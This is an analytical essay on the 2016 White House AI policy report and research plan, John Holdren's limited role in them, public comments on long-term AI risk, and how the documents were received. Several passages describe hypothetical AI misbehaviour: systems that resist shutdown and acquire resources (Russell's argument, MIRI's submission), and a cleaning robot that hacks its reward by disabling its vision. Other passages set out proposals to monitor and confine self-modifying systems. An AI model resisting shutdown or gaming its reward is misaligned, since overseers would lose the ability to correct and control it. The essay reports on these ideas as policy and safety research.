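# John Holdren, the White House AI Reports of 2016, and His Return to the Belfer Center

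## How Holdren's White House office came to write about AI

In October 2016, three months before President Barack Obama left office, the White House published two documents on artificial intelligence (AI). *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was a policy report that surveyed the technology and made recommendations to federal agencies. Its companion, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), was a plan for federally funded AI research. Both came from interagency groups of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) manages the council, and in 2016 that was the physicist John P. Holdren, who returned to Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs in February 2017. Holdren's name appears on the policy report, so readers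 could easily mistake it for his own work.

Holdren, born in Pennsylvania in 1944, studied aeronautics, astronautics and plasma physics at MIT and Stanford. He taught at Berkeley for more than two decades and moved to Harvard in 1996, where he directed the Belfer Center's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program. He made his name in energy, climate change and arms control, and AI was not one of his fields. From 1993 to 2003 he chaired the National Academy of Sciences' committee on arms control, and in 1995 he gave the Nobel Peace Prize lecture for the Pugwash Conferences, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He had served on President Clinton's council of science advisers before Obama chose him as science adviser in December 2008. The Senate confirmed him in March 2009, and he stayed until Obama's last day in office.

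A 1976 act of Congress created the office he ran. Its staff advise the president on science and technology policy and budgets, and agencies coordinate their research through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). Most of this work is persuasion, because the office does not regulate companies and neither body controls what an agency spends. Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, the two officials who sent out the research plan, wrote in their covering letter for the NSTC that the plan did not "define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies", which would continue to follow their own missions, authorities and budgets.

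### Why 2016

Ed Felten, a computer scientist and then deputy US chief technology officer in OSTP, announced the AI project on 3 May 2016. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) quotes his post at length. Felten's main reason was that, after years of slow progress, a run of breakthroughs had brought the field momentum and money. The National Science and Technology Council later wrote in its policy report that the best system's error rate in one well-known image-recognition contest fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

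Felten also had reasons related to the government's own work. Two of Obama's health programmes, the Precision Medicine Initiative and the Cancer Moonshot, would rely on AI to find patterns in medical data, and self-driving cars and drones were already raising regulatory questions. He listed jobs and control among his worries. AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways", he wrote, and people increasingly relied on them to advise on decisions and run machinery. Fortune (2016), covering the announcement that day, named displaced workers and autonomous weapons as the dangers.

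Felten promised a public report by the end of the year and described work for the new interagency group up to "the end of the Administration", which was a little over eight months away.

The case for a separate research plan was more bureaucratic. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, but the government's structure for coordinating computing research had no working group on AI. The task force that wrote the plan for the National Science and Technology Council began with the public-goods argument that federal money should go where industry was unlikely to invest. Companies were investing heavily in AI and would probably invest more, but a company has little reason to pay for research whose benefits it cannot keep.

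### From May to October

Felten announced a new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) and a series of four public workshops. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, due to meet for the first time the following week, would track progress in the field and coordinate what agencies did with it. The NSTC lists five workshops rather than four. The extra one was probably the Palo Alto session, since the other four match the subjects OSTP had set out in advance.

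| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Hosts alongside OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
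| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people came in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington session online. The New York organisers deliberately kept to the next five to ten years, with sessions on inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. A separate day in Pittsburgh covered safety.

While the workshops were still running, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for written views. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the Federal Register on 27 June, with a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words. It listed eleven topics, with legal and governance questions first and "the safety and control issues for AI" third. Others covered research gaps, training, data sets and incentive prizes, and the last was open to anything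 else. OSTP received 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them on 6 September and announced a White House event on AI for the Frontiers Conference that October.

Work on the research plan ran in parallel. On 15 June the new subcommittee asked an older NSTC group, the one for networking and information technology research, to produce the plan. That group set up a task force, which drew on the workshops, the public comments and a data call to agencies. The covering letters of the two finished documents are dated 12 and 13 October, but the White House released both on the same day, according to Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*. The process took a little over five months from first announcement to publication.

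### Who did the work

The subcommittee developed the policy report. Felten and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the subcommittee, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser in OSTP, was its executive secretary. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the Social Security Administration, as did seven White House offices. The NSTC's Committee on Technology then reviewed and concurred with the report.

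Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny led the task force that produced the research plan. Parker was a division director at the National Science Foundation, and Matheny ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funded high-risk research for the intelligence agencies. Garris was also a member, along with people from NASA, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and elsewhere. Biegel and Kurose, not Holdren, signed the covering letter.

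Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the letter that opens the policy report, and both documents list him as chair of the NSTC. In December, he and four other senior officials signed the Executive Office of the President's follow-up on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

There is little evidence that Holdren did more than that. Felten announced the project. Lyons was the contact for the Request for Information, and Ted Wackler, OSTP's deputy chief of staff, signed the notice. Felten and Lyons published the comments. The rosters and acknowledgements give Holdren no drafting role. He presumably approved the project, since his own staff led it for most of a year, and he may well have read drafts and argued over them, which would leave few public traces. But nothing in these records shows that he started the project or shaped its conclusions.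 The letter he signed with Smith forecast that machines with broad human-level intelligence were very unlikely within 20 years. That is about as close as the 2016 papers come to giving his own view on AI, though it appears in a joint letter introducing a committee's findings.

One academic bibliography misleadingly credits the policy report to Holdren and Bruce (2016), apparently because Holdren and Afua Bruce, the NSTC's executive director, are the first two people named on its roster. Neither appears on the roster of the subcommittee that developed the report.

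### What the public told the White House about long-term risk

The comments, collected in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), vary widely. Google's research lab X and the chipmaker NVIDIA sent careful essays. A truck driver warned that automation would take his job, and someone else wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!" One contributor accounts for three of the numbered entries, and another's comment appears twice. The 161 responses are therefore useful for their arguments, but not as a measure of how opinion divided in the country or among experts.

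The fullest case for taking long-term risk seriously came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI's submission rests on a point from Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Suppose a system optimises a function of several variables, but the objective its designers wrote depends on only some of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad. A system told only to shorten delivery times, for instance, might make the roads less safe. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, whatever its task, because both help it succeed.

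The worry, then, is about competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and MIRI wanted technical work on it to begin before such systems existed. It proposed three kinds of research:

- specifying objectives that capture what the operators intend, for example with systems that infer a person's goals from behaviour;
- making systems pursue their objectives reliably, with mathematical guarantees where possible;
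- making systems tolerant of design errors, for example by writing objectives that let people shut a system down without giving it a reason to prevent or to cause the shutdown.

Others made similar requests, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints a selection. Nick Bostrom, for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed four "shovel ready" topics: keeping a system behaving as intended when human feedback becomes sparse, making sure it does not resist interruption, stopping it from gaming its reward, and inferring what users want even when they are not perfectly rational. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old, wrote that AI would eventually need to understand its users' values and be aligned with them. The field calls this value alignment, which means making a system's goals match what its designers and users want. Goodfellow argued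 that public money could help researchers start early instead of reacting after serious problems had occurred.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers, took a position in between. Stephen Smith, writing for it, called for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" that would draw on older branches of engineering. He also wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. He gave high-speed trading as an example of an arms race already under way. But he wrote, without citing a survey, that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and he argued that false perceptions of threat should not hold research back. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, said superhuman general AI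 was decades away, if it ever came.

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed the fear of rogue AI. He argued that it depended on the idea that machines could become sentient and acquire a will of their own, when in fact AI works within the limits people set. This does not really address MIRI's argument. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, had told OSTP that researchers' concerns had little to do with films in which machines wake up and rebel. Russell's point about unconstrained variables does not depend on consciousness either, because a system can follow its instructions to the letter and still do damage.

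Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a better objection. He argued that nobody had shown runaway AI to be a real-world possibility or quantified the risk, though he did not claim it was impossible. He thought that officials who talked about doomsday without such evidence would invite bad regulation and delay benefits, especially in medicine. He approvingly quoted the reminder in Felten's announcement that current AI was "confined to narrow, specific tasks". Goodfellow and Bostrom were asking only for inexpensive research now to guard against a risk that nobody can yet measure, and Hagemann's objection leaves open whether that research is worth funding.

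Companies did not all agree with the Chamber. Booz Allen Hamilton, the consultancy, complained of "hysteria" over killer robots but also asked OSTP to lead the world on AI ethics. X endorsed the research agenda of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a recent paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, and MIRI recommended the same paper. Manuel Beltran of Boeing was more pessimistic than most of the safety researchers. He saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in artificial general intelligence, though he thought narrow AI was clearly worth having.

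The two sides were closer on regulation than their language suggests. Soares and Hagemann both advised against broad intervention. AAAI wanted model laws, but built up gradually, according to the area of use and the degree of autonomy allowed. In the report published by the National Science and Technology Council, the subcommittee wrote that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research or practice inadvisable for the time being. Their main disagreement was over how much attention and money the government should give to systems that did not yet exist, and Felten's group found no consensus on that question in the comments.

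## What the two reports said about safety and governance

In line with the public comments, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* proposed no broad regulation of AI. AI often reaches the public inside products that an agency already regulates, such as cars and aircraft, so the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee advised regulators to weigh the risks AI reduces alongside those it adds, and then to ask whether existing rules already address them. If they don't, the agency should adapt the rules. If the new rules would raise costs or delay useful products, the agency should look for ways to reduce those costs or delays without weakening protections for safety and fair competition.

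The subcommittee attributed the case against broad regulation to the commenters and did not argue it separately. It did argue that regulators needed to understand the technology. In Recommendations 5 and 6, it asked agencies to include technical experts in senior policy discussions and to borrow staff through exchange programs with universities and state governments. This approach works best where an agency already has jurisdiction. It is less useful for a general-purpose system that falls outside every regulator's sector, a case the subcommittee's chapter on regulation did not address.

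### The example of automated vehicles

Driving in the United States led to about one death for every 100 million vehicle miles. That is tens of thousands of deaths a year, but a machine would still find the rate hard to match. Nobody can write a short description of what a driver does. A good driver obeys traffic law but will cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. Each such situation is rare, but there are many of them, and a system that mishandles too many will kill more people than human drivers do.

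Rare cases are especially difficult for machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers can be more confident that the system will handle a situation correctly if the training examples include something similar, but it is hard to collect enough examples of rare events.

Testing has the same problem. The subcommittee did no calculation, but a rough one shows how much driving a test would take. If an automated fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it covers *m* miles without a death is about e^(−*m*/100,000,000), which drops to 5 per cent at around 300 million miles. A company that counted only deaths would have to drive that far without one before it could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, to be at least as safe as people.

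Near misses are much more common than deaths, so data on them could reveal problems sooner. Commercial aviation had ways of sharing such data across the industry. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the car industry had nothing comparable, and states and localities collected safety information inconsistently or not at all, except on fatal accidents. Recommendation 7 was that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers on sharing more safety data.

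The department was already expanding permissions gradually. Its rule for small drones took effect on 29 August 2016 and allowed commercial flights in daylight, up to 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator, but not over people. Officials planned to relax these limits as safety data came in. In September the department published guidance for cars, with a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. In Recommendation 9 the subcommittee asked it to keep developing the rules gradually.

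This is a sensible way to govern drones, because their early failures are likely to be small and regulators can learn from them. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that its early failures would be small.

### Why the committee thought superintelligence could wait

The subcommittee distinguished Narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translation or image recognition, from General AI, a hypothetical future system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks. Its argument about General AI takes up less than a page and begins with the consensus among private-sector experts, shared by the National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology, that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Researchers had tried for decades to reach it by extending narrow systems and had made little headway, apparently because each application needed its own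 methods. A footnote cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, though it took forty.

The subcommittee then described the fear that a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. If such machines controlled critical systems, humans could lose control of their future or die out. The subcommittee added that many researchers instead expected AI systems to be helpful assistants and teammates.

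The committee's main claim was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, among others, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The committee thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said it "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

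This is reasonable if General AI is far away and near-term work builds the capacity that people will need later. There is some reason to believe the second condition. Methods for checking that a car's software does what its designers intended may carry over to more capable systems, and an agency that has hired AI experts to regulate drones will still have them when harder problems arise.

The argument fails for measures that are worth taking only if the fears are justified. Officials who saw a serious chance of an uncontrollable system within 20 years might want limits on who could build the most capable systems, or a treaty to stop countries racing to build them. Concerns about privacy or road safety give little reason for either measure. A treaty can also take many years to negotiate, so a government that waited for clear signs of danger might start too late.

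The committee also made its claim easier to defend by including research on long-term risks in the shared package. That research is mostly a precaution against the feared outcomes, so a government that thought them likely would spend far more on it than one that thought the fears baseless. Two governments could therefore adopt the same list of policies with very different budgets. In HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, a critic read the passage as a bet that the warnings could be dealt with later.

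The committee had expected work on present harms to help prepare for longer-term risks as well. By 2023 there was some evidence that policies for the two could compete. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that talk of superintelligence had begun to shape what governments did, and gave the example of Britain's forthcoming AI summit, which the organisers had centred on safety rather than privacy, labour or human rights.

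### How far away was General AI?

Much of this depends on the forecast, and the council's papers are inconsistent about it. Holdren and Smith's forecast of "very unlikely" within 20 years runs to 2036, but later in the same document the subcommittee cited a survey in which half of the researchers gave at least even odds by 2040.

For that survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies from 549 people. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Drawing a straight line between the first two gives a chance of about 40 per cent by 2036. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors, the median dates for 10 and 50 per cent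 were 2024 and 2050, which gives a little under 30 per cent by the same method. These estimates are crude, because a line through medians is not anybody's forecast, but neither is low enough to be called "very unlikely".

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) includes the criticism that those 29 were the only leading experts in the sample and that the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Being able to carry out most professions is also arguably a lower bar than matching people at every cognitive task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses for comparison a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who put even odds at 2058.

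"Decades" was therefore a fair description of the middle of expert opinion, but "very unlikely" within 20 years was a stronger claim than the subcommittee's evidence supported. In a footnote, the subcommittee itself gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. The National Science and Technology Council's task force was more careful in the research plan, writing that there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers thought general AI was still decades off.

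The subcommittee reported the survey's predicted dates but not its answers about harm. Müller and Bostrom had asked people to assume that such machines would exist one day and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 per cent to the worst effect, an existential catastrophe, and the most-cited authors among them gave it 8 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but even 8 per cent is high for such a catastrophe, and officials deciding how much attention the fears deserved would have had reason to want to see the figure.

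### Watching for General AI

If policy can wait until General AI is closer, someone has to notice when it is, and long-range forecasts were not going to help much. The National Science and Technology Council cited one review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, and in most of them the forecaster expected General AI within 20 years.

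The subcommittee suggested repeating expert surveys often enough to see opinions change, running prediction markets, and following trends in publications and patents. It thought a list of milestones would be particularly valuable. When officials asked researchers at the workshops what might show that General AI was approaching, the answers were of three kinds:

- **Broader, less structured tasks.** A single system would gradually cover more of what people do. One milestone would be a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
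- **Unified methods.** AI in 2016 relied on separate techniques for separate problems, so a sign of progress would be one method that could do the work of several.
- **Solutions to particular technical problems.** Researchers most often named transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to learn another faster. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

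Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee would monitor progress, update the list of milestones, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. The government would also monitor AI in other countries (Recommendation 11), and companies would tell it how they were progressing and whether they expected to reach a milestone soon (Recommendation 12).

Obama described a similar idea in an interview with Wired, which MIRI quoted when the policy report came out. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If people saw it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could deal with it.

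Obama and the subcommittee were both counting on an early, easily recognised warning. But the milestones had no thresholds, and the subcommittee did not say what the government should do when a system reached a milestone. It also depended on companies to volunteer information. The subcommittee warned that competition might make commercial labs more secretive, and they would have most to hide when they were close to a breakthrough.

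### Safety and fairness in existing systems

The National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee put fairness and safety in the same chapter of the policy report because it thought they were related technical problems. In both, developers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to collect enough evidence for others to trust the result.

A model can treat people unfairly even if its developers are not prejudiced and its data accurately represents the population. The subcommittee borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who imagined a model for detecting false names on a website. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to flag first names that appear only once. It then wrongly flags members of a small ethnic group with distinctive names because there are few of them.

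Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that extensive testing was the best available protection. He said developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and write specialised tests for each. Overall accuracy can hide terrible mistakes. One photo-captioning model was right about a high percentage of pictures but labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. Moore's method would catch an error like that if somebody thought to test for it, but it offers much less protection against failures that nobody has imagined.

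For safety, the subcommittee set a strict standard. Unless practitioners had justified confidence that a system was safe and controllable, they "cannot and should not" deploy it. The subcommittee did not say who would enforce this. The main difficulty it saw was moving a system from the laboratory into a world full of things its designers had not anticipated, and it quoted five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken in Pittsburgh. A cleaning robot illustrates each of them:

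- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns its reward when it finds no mess disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot keep asking people what they have lost.
- **Safe exploration:** it can experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
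- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

The subcommittee summed these examples up as the problem of giving machines common sense. That description fits the mop and the electrical outlet, but it fits reward hacking less well, because a robot that blinds itself may understand perfectly how its reward works. The fault is in the objective, as in Russell's point about unconstrained variables, and a smarter robot would be better at exploiting that fault.

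The chapter ends with four recommendations. In Recommendation 16, the subcommittee asked federal agencies to take extra care that the AI systems they used for important decisions about individuals were effective and fair. Recommendation 17 extended similar checks to systems that state and local governments bought with federal grants. The subcommittee also asked schools and universities to include ethics, security, privacy and safety in AI courses (Recommendation 18), and asked AI and safety professionals to build a mature field of AI safety engineering, much like the discipline AAAI had proposed (Recommendation 19). Only the first two recommendations involve any use of government power, and they cover only the government's own decisions and money, so a company that sold nothing to public bodies would not have had to change anything.

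The subcommittee mostly restated existing policy on autonomous weapons. A 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force on its own, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons. In international talks, the United States insisted that every weapon had to comply with humanitarian law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Some other countries focused on "meaningful human control", which the subcommittee called an undefined term. In Recommendation 23, the subcommittee urged the government to finish a single policy for all agencies.

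### Safety in the research plan

The National Science and Technology Council's task force set out seven strategies in the research plan: long-term research; collaboration between people and AI; ethical, legal and social implications; safety and security; shared data and testing environments; standards and benchmarks; and the research workforce. It noted that they were not listed in order of importance.

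Strategy 4, on safety and security, opens with four sources of risk. AI systems often work in environments with too many possible conditions to test them all. Some continue to learn after deployment, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Programmers find it difficult to translate human goals into instructions, so the software's goal may differ from the one they intended. People also respond to machines in different ways, which can affect how safely the system works. The third risk, called goal misspecification by the task force, is the one Russell had emphasised. The plan presents it as an ordinary engineering hazard that can affect any system.

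The task force wanted research in five areas, beginning with explainability. Many systems give users no reasons for their results, which is a serious problem for a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. Some techniques, such as decision trees, have explanations built in but are generally less accurate. To build trust, the task force wanted people to be able to see and audit how systems operate, and users to be able to take back control when they wished.

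It also called for better verification and validation. Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation establishes that it meets its users' needs. The difference matters for goal misspecification because a system can exactly meet a badly written specification. Systems that ran on their own for long periods might also need to diagnose and repair their own faults. Security research would address attacks specific to AI, such as contaminating training data or wearing a prosthetic to fool a face-recognition system.

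The fifth area was "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", to which the task force gave two sentences. AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. To keep such systems safe, the task force called for four kinds of research:

- architectures that monitor a system and check that its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals;
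- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification, so that a system cannot rewrite its way out of them.

Bostrom had also asked for work on value learning. The public comments may have influenced this passage, but the task force's footnote on safety research cites academic work, including a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence.

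The policy report is more skeptical about long-term risks. The National Science and Technology Council's committee called them "speculative" and added in a footnote that it is far from certain that an explosive growth in intelligence is likely "or even possible". The task force simply listed the problem as something to study. These positions are compatible, because the committee also endorsed long-term research, and it is easier to put a topic on a research agenda than to base policy on it. But someone who read only the policy report would not learn that a federal plan called for work on confining self-modifying AI.

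Under Strategy 1, the National Science and Technology Council's task force also recommended research aimed at creating general AI, which it expected to take a long, sustained effort. It did not say whether the safety work had to be finished first.

The reports set no budget for either kind of research. The task force recommended that agencies draw up a framework for carrying out the plan and acknowledged that this might require new funding programmes, but it gave no figure for any strategy. In Recommendation 13 of the policy report, the subcommittee called for a steady increase in federal and private spending on AI research, also without a figure. The government expected to spend about $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research in 2016, but neither report shows how much of that was for safety.

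## How the reports were received and what became of them

MIRI gave one of the warmest responses, calling the result "very promising", even though the policy report had set aside MIRI's main worry. The National Science and Technology Council's committee had written that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

MIRI had asked for very little policy. Soares had advised against broad regulation and wanted attention and money for technical research. MIRI praised the committee's recommendation of research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, though the committee had attached no money to it. The subcommittee had also discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion in a White House document, gone through the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited a MIRI paper on famous AI predictions. Andrew Critch, another MIRI researcher,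 had asked for AI researchers to learn a "security mindset", the habit of searching creatively for ways a system could fail. The recommendations on safety teaching and safety engineering partly met this request.

Other groups also emphasized the parts of the reports that matched their own interests. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, quoted the line that AI systems must be "open, transparent, and understandable". It then mentioned EPIC's campaign for algorithmic transparency and its lawsuits over drones and autonomous cars, and made no criticism. *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016), written for the Computing Community Consortium, which had co-hosted the Washington workshop, highlighted five recommendations of interest to computing researchers: using AI for public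 benefit, open training data, agencies' ability to use AI, cybersecurity and long-term research. It left out the recommendation to build a field of AI safety engineering, although researchers would have had to do much of that work.

### The press and the postponed questions

Dave Gershgorn of Quartz thought the most important news for researchers was that the White House was not pushing for broad regulation. But he complained in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) that officials had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators. He also noted that the attractive futures in the reports, such as automated factories that brought production back to the United States, depended mainly on economic forces and not on government programmes. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, also highlighted the light approach to regulation but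 did not share his complaint.

Kelsey Atherton of Popular Science was more forgiving. He expected the next president and Congress to take up the debate and thought the White House had at least started asking questions. He was less convinced by the proposal to retrain workers. He pointed out that matching faces in photographs takes patience and a good memory, and that someone who does that job would need years to learn the computer science required to build a system that does it.

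The best reply to Gershgorn is that OSTP could not have settled most of these questions, because it had no power to regulate and the administration had only three months left. The administration had also promised a separate study of jobs by the end of the year. These reasons do less to excuse the lack of ways to measure progress, which officials could have chosen themselves. A week after publication, Federal News Network asked Terah Lyons how to benchmark the White House's vision for AI. "I don't know the answer to that," she said, because it depended on where the technology went. She suggested better public services and lower costs for taxpayers as possible signs of progress.

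### The academic critique

The most thorough criticism came from Cath, Wachter and colleagues at Oxford. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), compared the policy report with 2016 documents from committees of the European Parliament and the House of Commons. They liked OSTP's public consultation and its attention to diversity in the AI workforce. Their main complaint was that none of the three documents set out what kind of society AI should serve, and they feared that companies would decide this by default. They also thought the American report relied on the free market without acknowledging it.

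In fairness, a subcommittee of federal officials is an odd body to write a social philosophy, and one written in October 2016 would not have bound the next president. Cath and colleagues acknowledged that a comprehensive vision might not have been the aim. Still, trusting innovation to bring social benefits is already a view about society, and the subcommittee could have defended it openly instead of relying on what the commenters had said.

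They also thought fitting AI into existing regulation was like putting "new round pegs into old square holes". They wanted a larger role for government and suggested considering a new federal body for robotics and related AI. The European Parliament's committee had proposed a similar agency of regulators and outside experts, which would also run a register of smart robots.

The subcommittee's approach is easier to defend for cars and aircraft, because those regulators already had legal powers and experienced staff, while a new agency would have needed an act of Congress. The European committee was only making recommendations, and its proposed charter for robotics was not binding. But by 2021 the European Commission had drafted an AI Act that covered AI well beyond robots, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's global turnover or €30 million (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, *Achieving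 a ‘Good AI Society’*, 2021). A general law of that kind can cover systems that fall outside every existing regulator's sector, which the American approach handled worst.

Several of the Oxford criticisms were narrower:

- **Transparency.** The subcommittee relied on it to deal with unfairness but recommended no particular method. Officials could hardly prescribe one, because the research plan's authors had found few ways of explaining what deep-learning systems do. They could still have asked developers to disclose how they had tested a system, which requires no explanation of its inner workings.
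- **Unbiased data.** Cath and colleagues asked who would have the authority to declare a data set unbiased, and who would certify it. The 2016 documents offer no good answer.
- **Ethics training.** Governments might use it to pass responsibility to companies and citizens. The subcommittee had anticipated part of this and wrote that ethics "alone is not sufficient" without technical tools, but it left those tools to the developers too.
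- **Autonomous weapons.** Cath and colleagues found a policy consistent with humanitarian law less than fully satisfactory and wanted new shared values for AI-influenced conflict. The existing law at least applied already, and governments might take years to agree on anything new.

Finally, they doubted that anyone would carry the work forward. They wrote in early 2017 that the Trump administration was paying little attention to AI and had few staff to implement the recommendations, and they warned that the research plan might "remain only aspirational".

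### From Obama to Trump

The outgoing administration carried out one recommendation itself. Recommendation 15 had called for a White House study of AI's economic effects by the end of 2016, and the Executive Office of the President published it in December. The study predicted that AI would raise productivity, change the skills employers wanted, affect places and groups unevenly, and destroy some jobs while creating others. Some workers would lose out in the short run, and perhaps for longer if policy was poor. At a minimum, drivers' and cashiers' jobs would shrink in number or change. Beyond that, the study left open whether AI would have no large new effect on the economy or cause a much bigger shock.

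*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* proposed investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and helping workers through the transition. Cath and colleagues objected that little of this was specific to AI, and the report itself had called many of its proposals important whether or not AI-driven automation arrived. The National Science and Technology Council's committee had reasoned similarly about superintelligence. The reasoning is more convincing for jobs, because a cashier who loses work to a machine needs much the same help as one who loses it to a recession. A system that escapes human control, however, may have little in common with ordinary software failures.

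Donald Trump took office in January 2017. AI appeared in his administration's National Security Strategy that year, but OSTP did not hold its first large event on the subject, a summit on AI for American industry, until May 2018. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the administration ordered a revision of the research plan in August 2018, and in February 2019 Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets. Cath and colleagues were roughly right about the first year but too pessimistic about the period that followed.

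Some of the same people stayed involved. Lynne Parker, who had co-led the task force behind the 2016 plan, was deputy US chief technology officer under Trump by February 2020. That month, MeriTalk reported on a progress review that she and Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer, had introduced. Lyons became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that develops good practice. Jason Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later became head of the RAND Corporation, both of which advise governments on AI. Felten returned to Princeton.

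In 2019 the council also called the first plan "prescient" and wrote that countries around the world had "followed suit" with their own versions, though it named none of them in that passage. China issued a national AI plan in July 2017, nine months after the American documents, but the order of publication does not show that Chinese officials drew on them.

### Three versions of the research plan

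| Version | Strategies | Treatment of long-term safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Seven | A short subsection on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", with four research topics |
| June 2019 | Eight, adding partnerships with industry and others | The same subsection and topics |
| May 2023 | Nine, adding international collaboration | No separate subsection, but a paragraph that names existential risk |

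When the Trump administration asked for comments on the 2016 plan, it received nearly 50 responses, and none called for dropping any of its strategies. Commenters wanted more work on making AI trustworthy, as the National Science and Technology Council noted when it published the updated plan. The update kept all the long-term topics, including value learning and confinement.

The new material on safety was mostly about attackers. Researchers had learned more about how to trick a system with altered inputs, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it, and the National Science and Technology Council admitted that solutions "remain elusive". It listed three new research programmes at the intelligence and defence research agencies, all meant to protect AI against attack or deception, and none on value alignment. This suggests that the long-term topics stayed in the text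 more easily than they attracted funding, though agencies may have funded such work under other headings.

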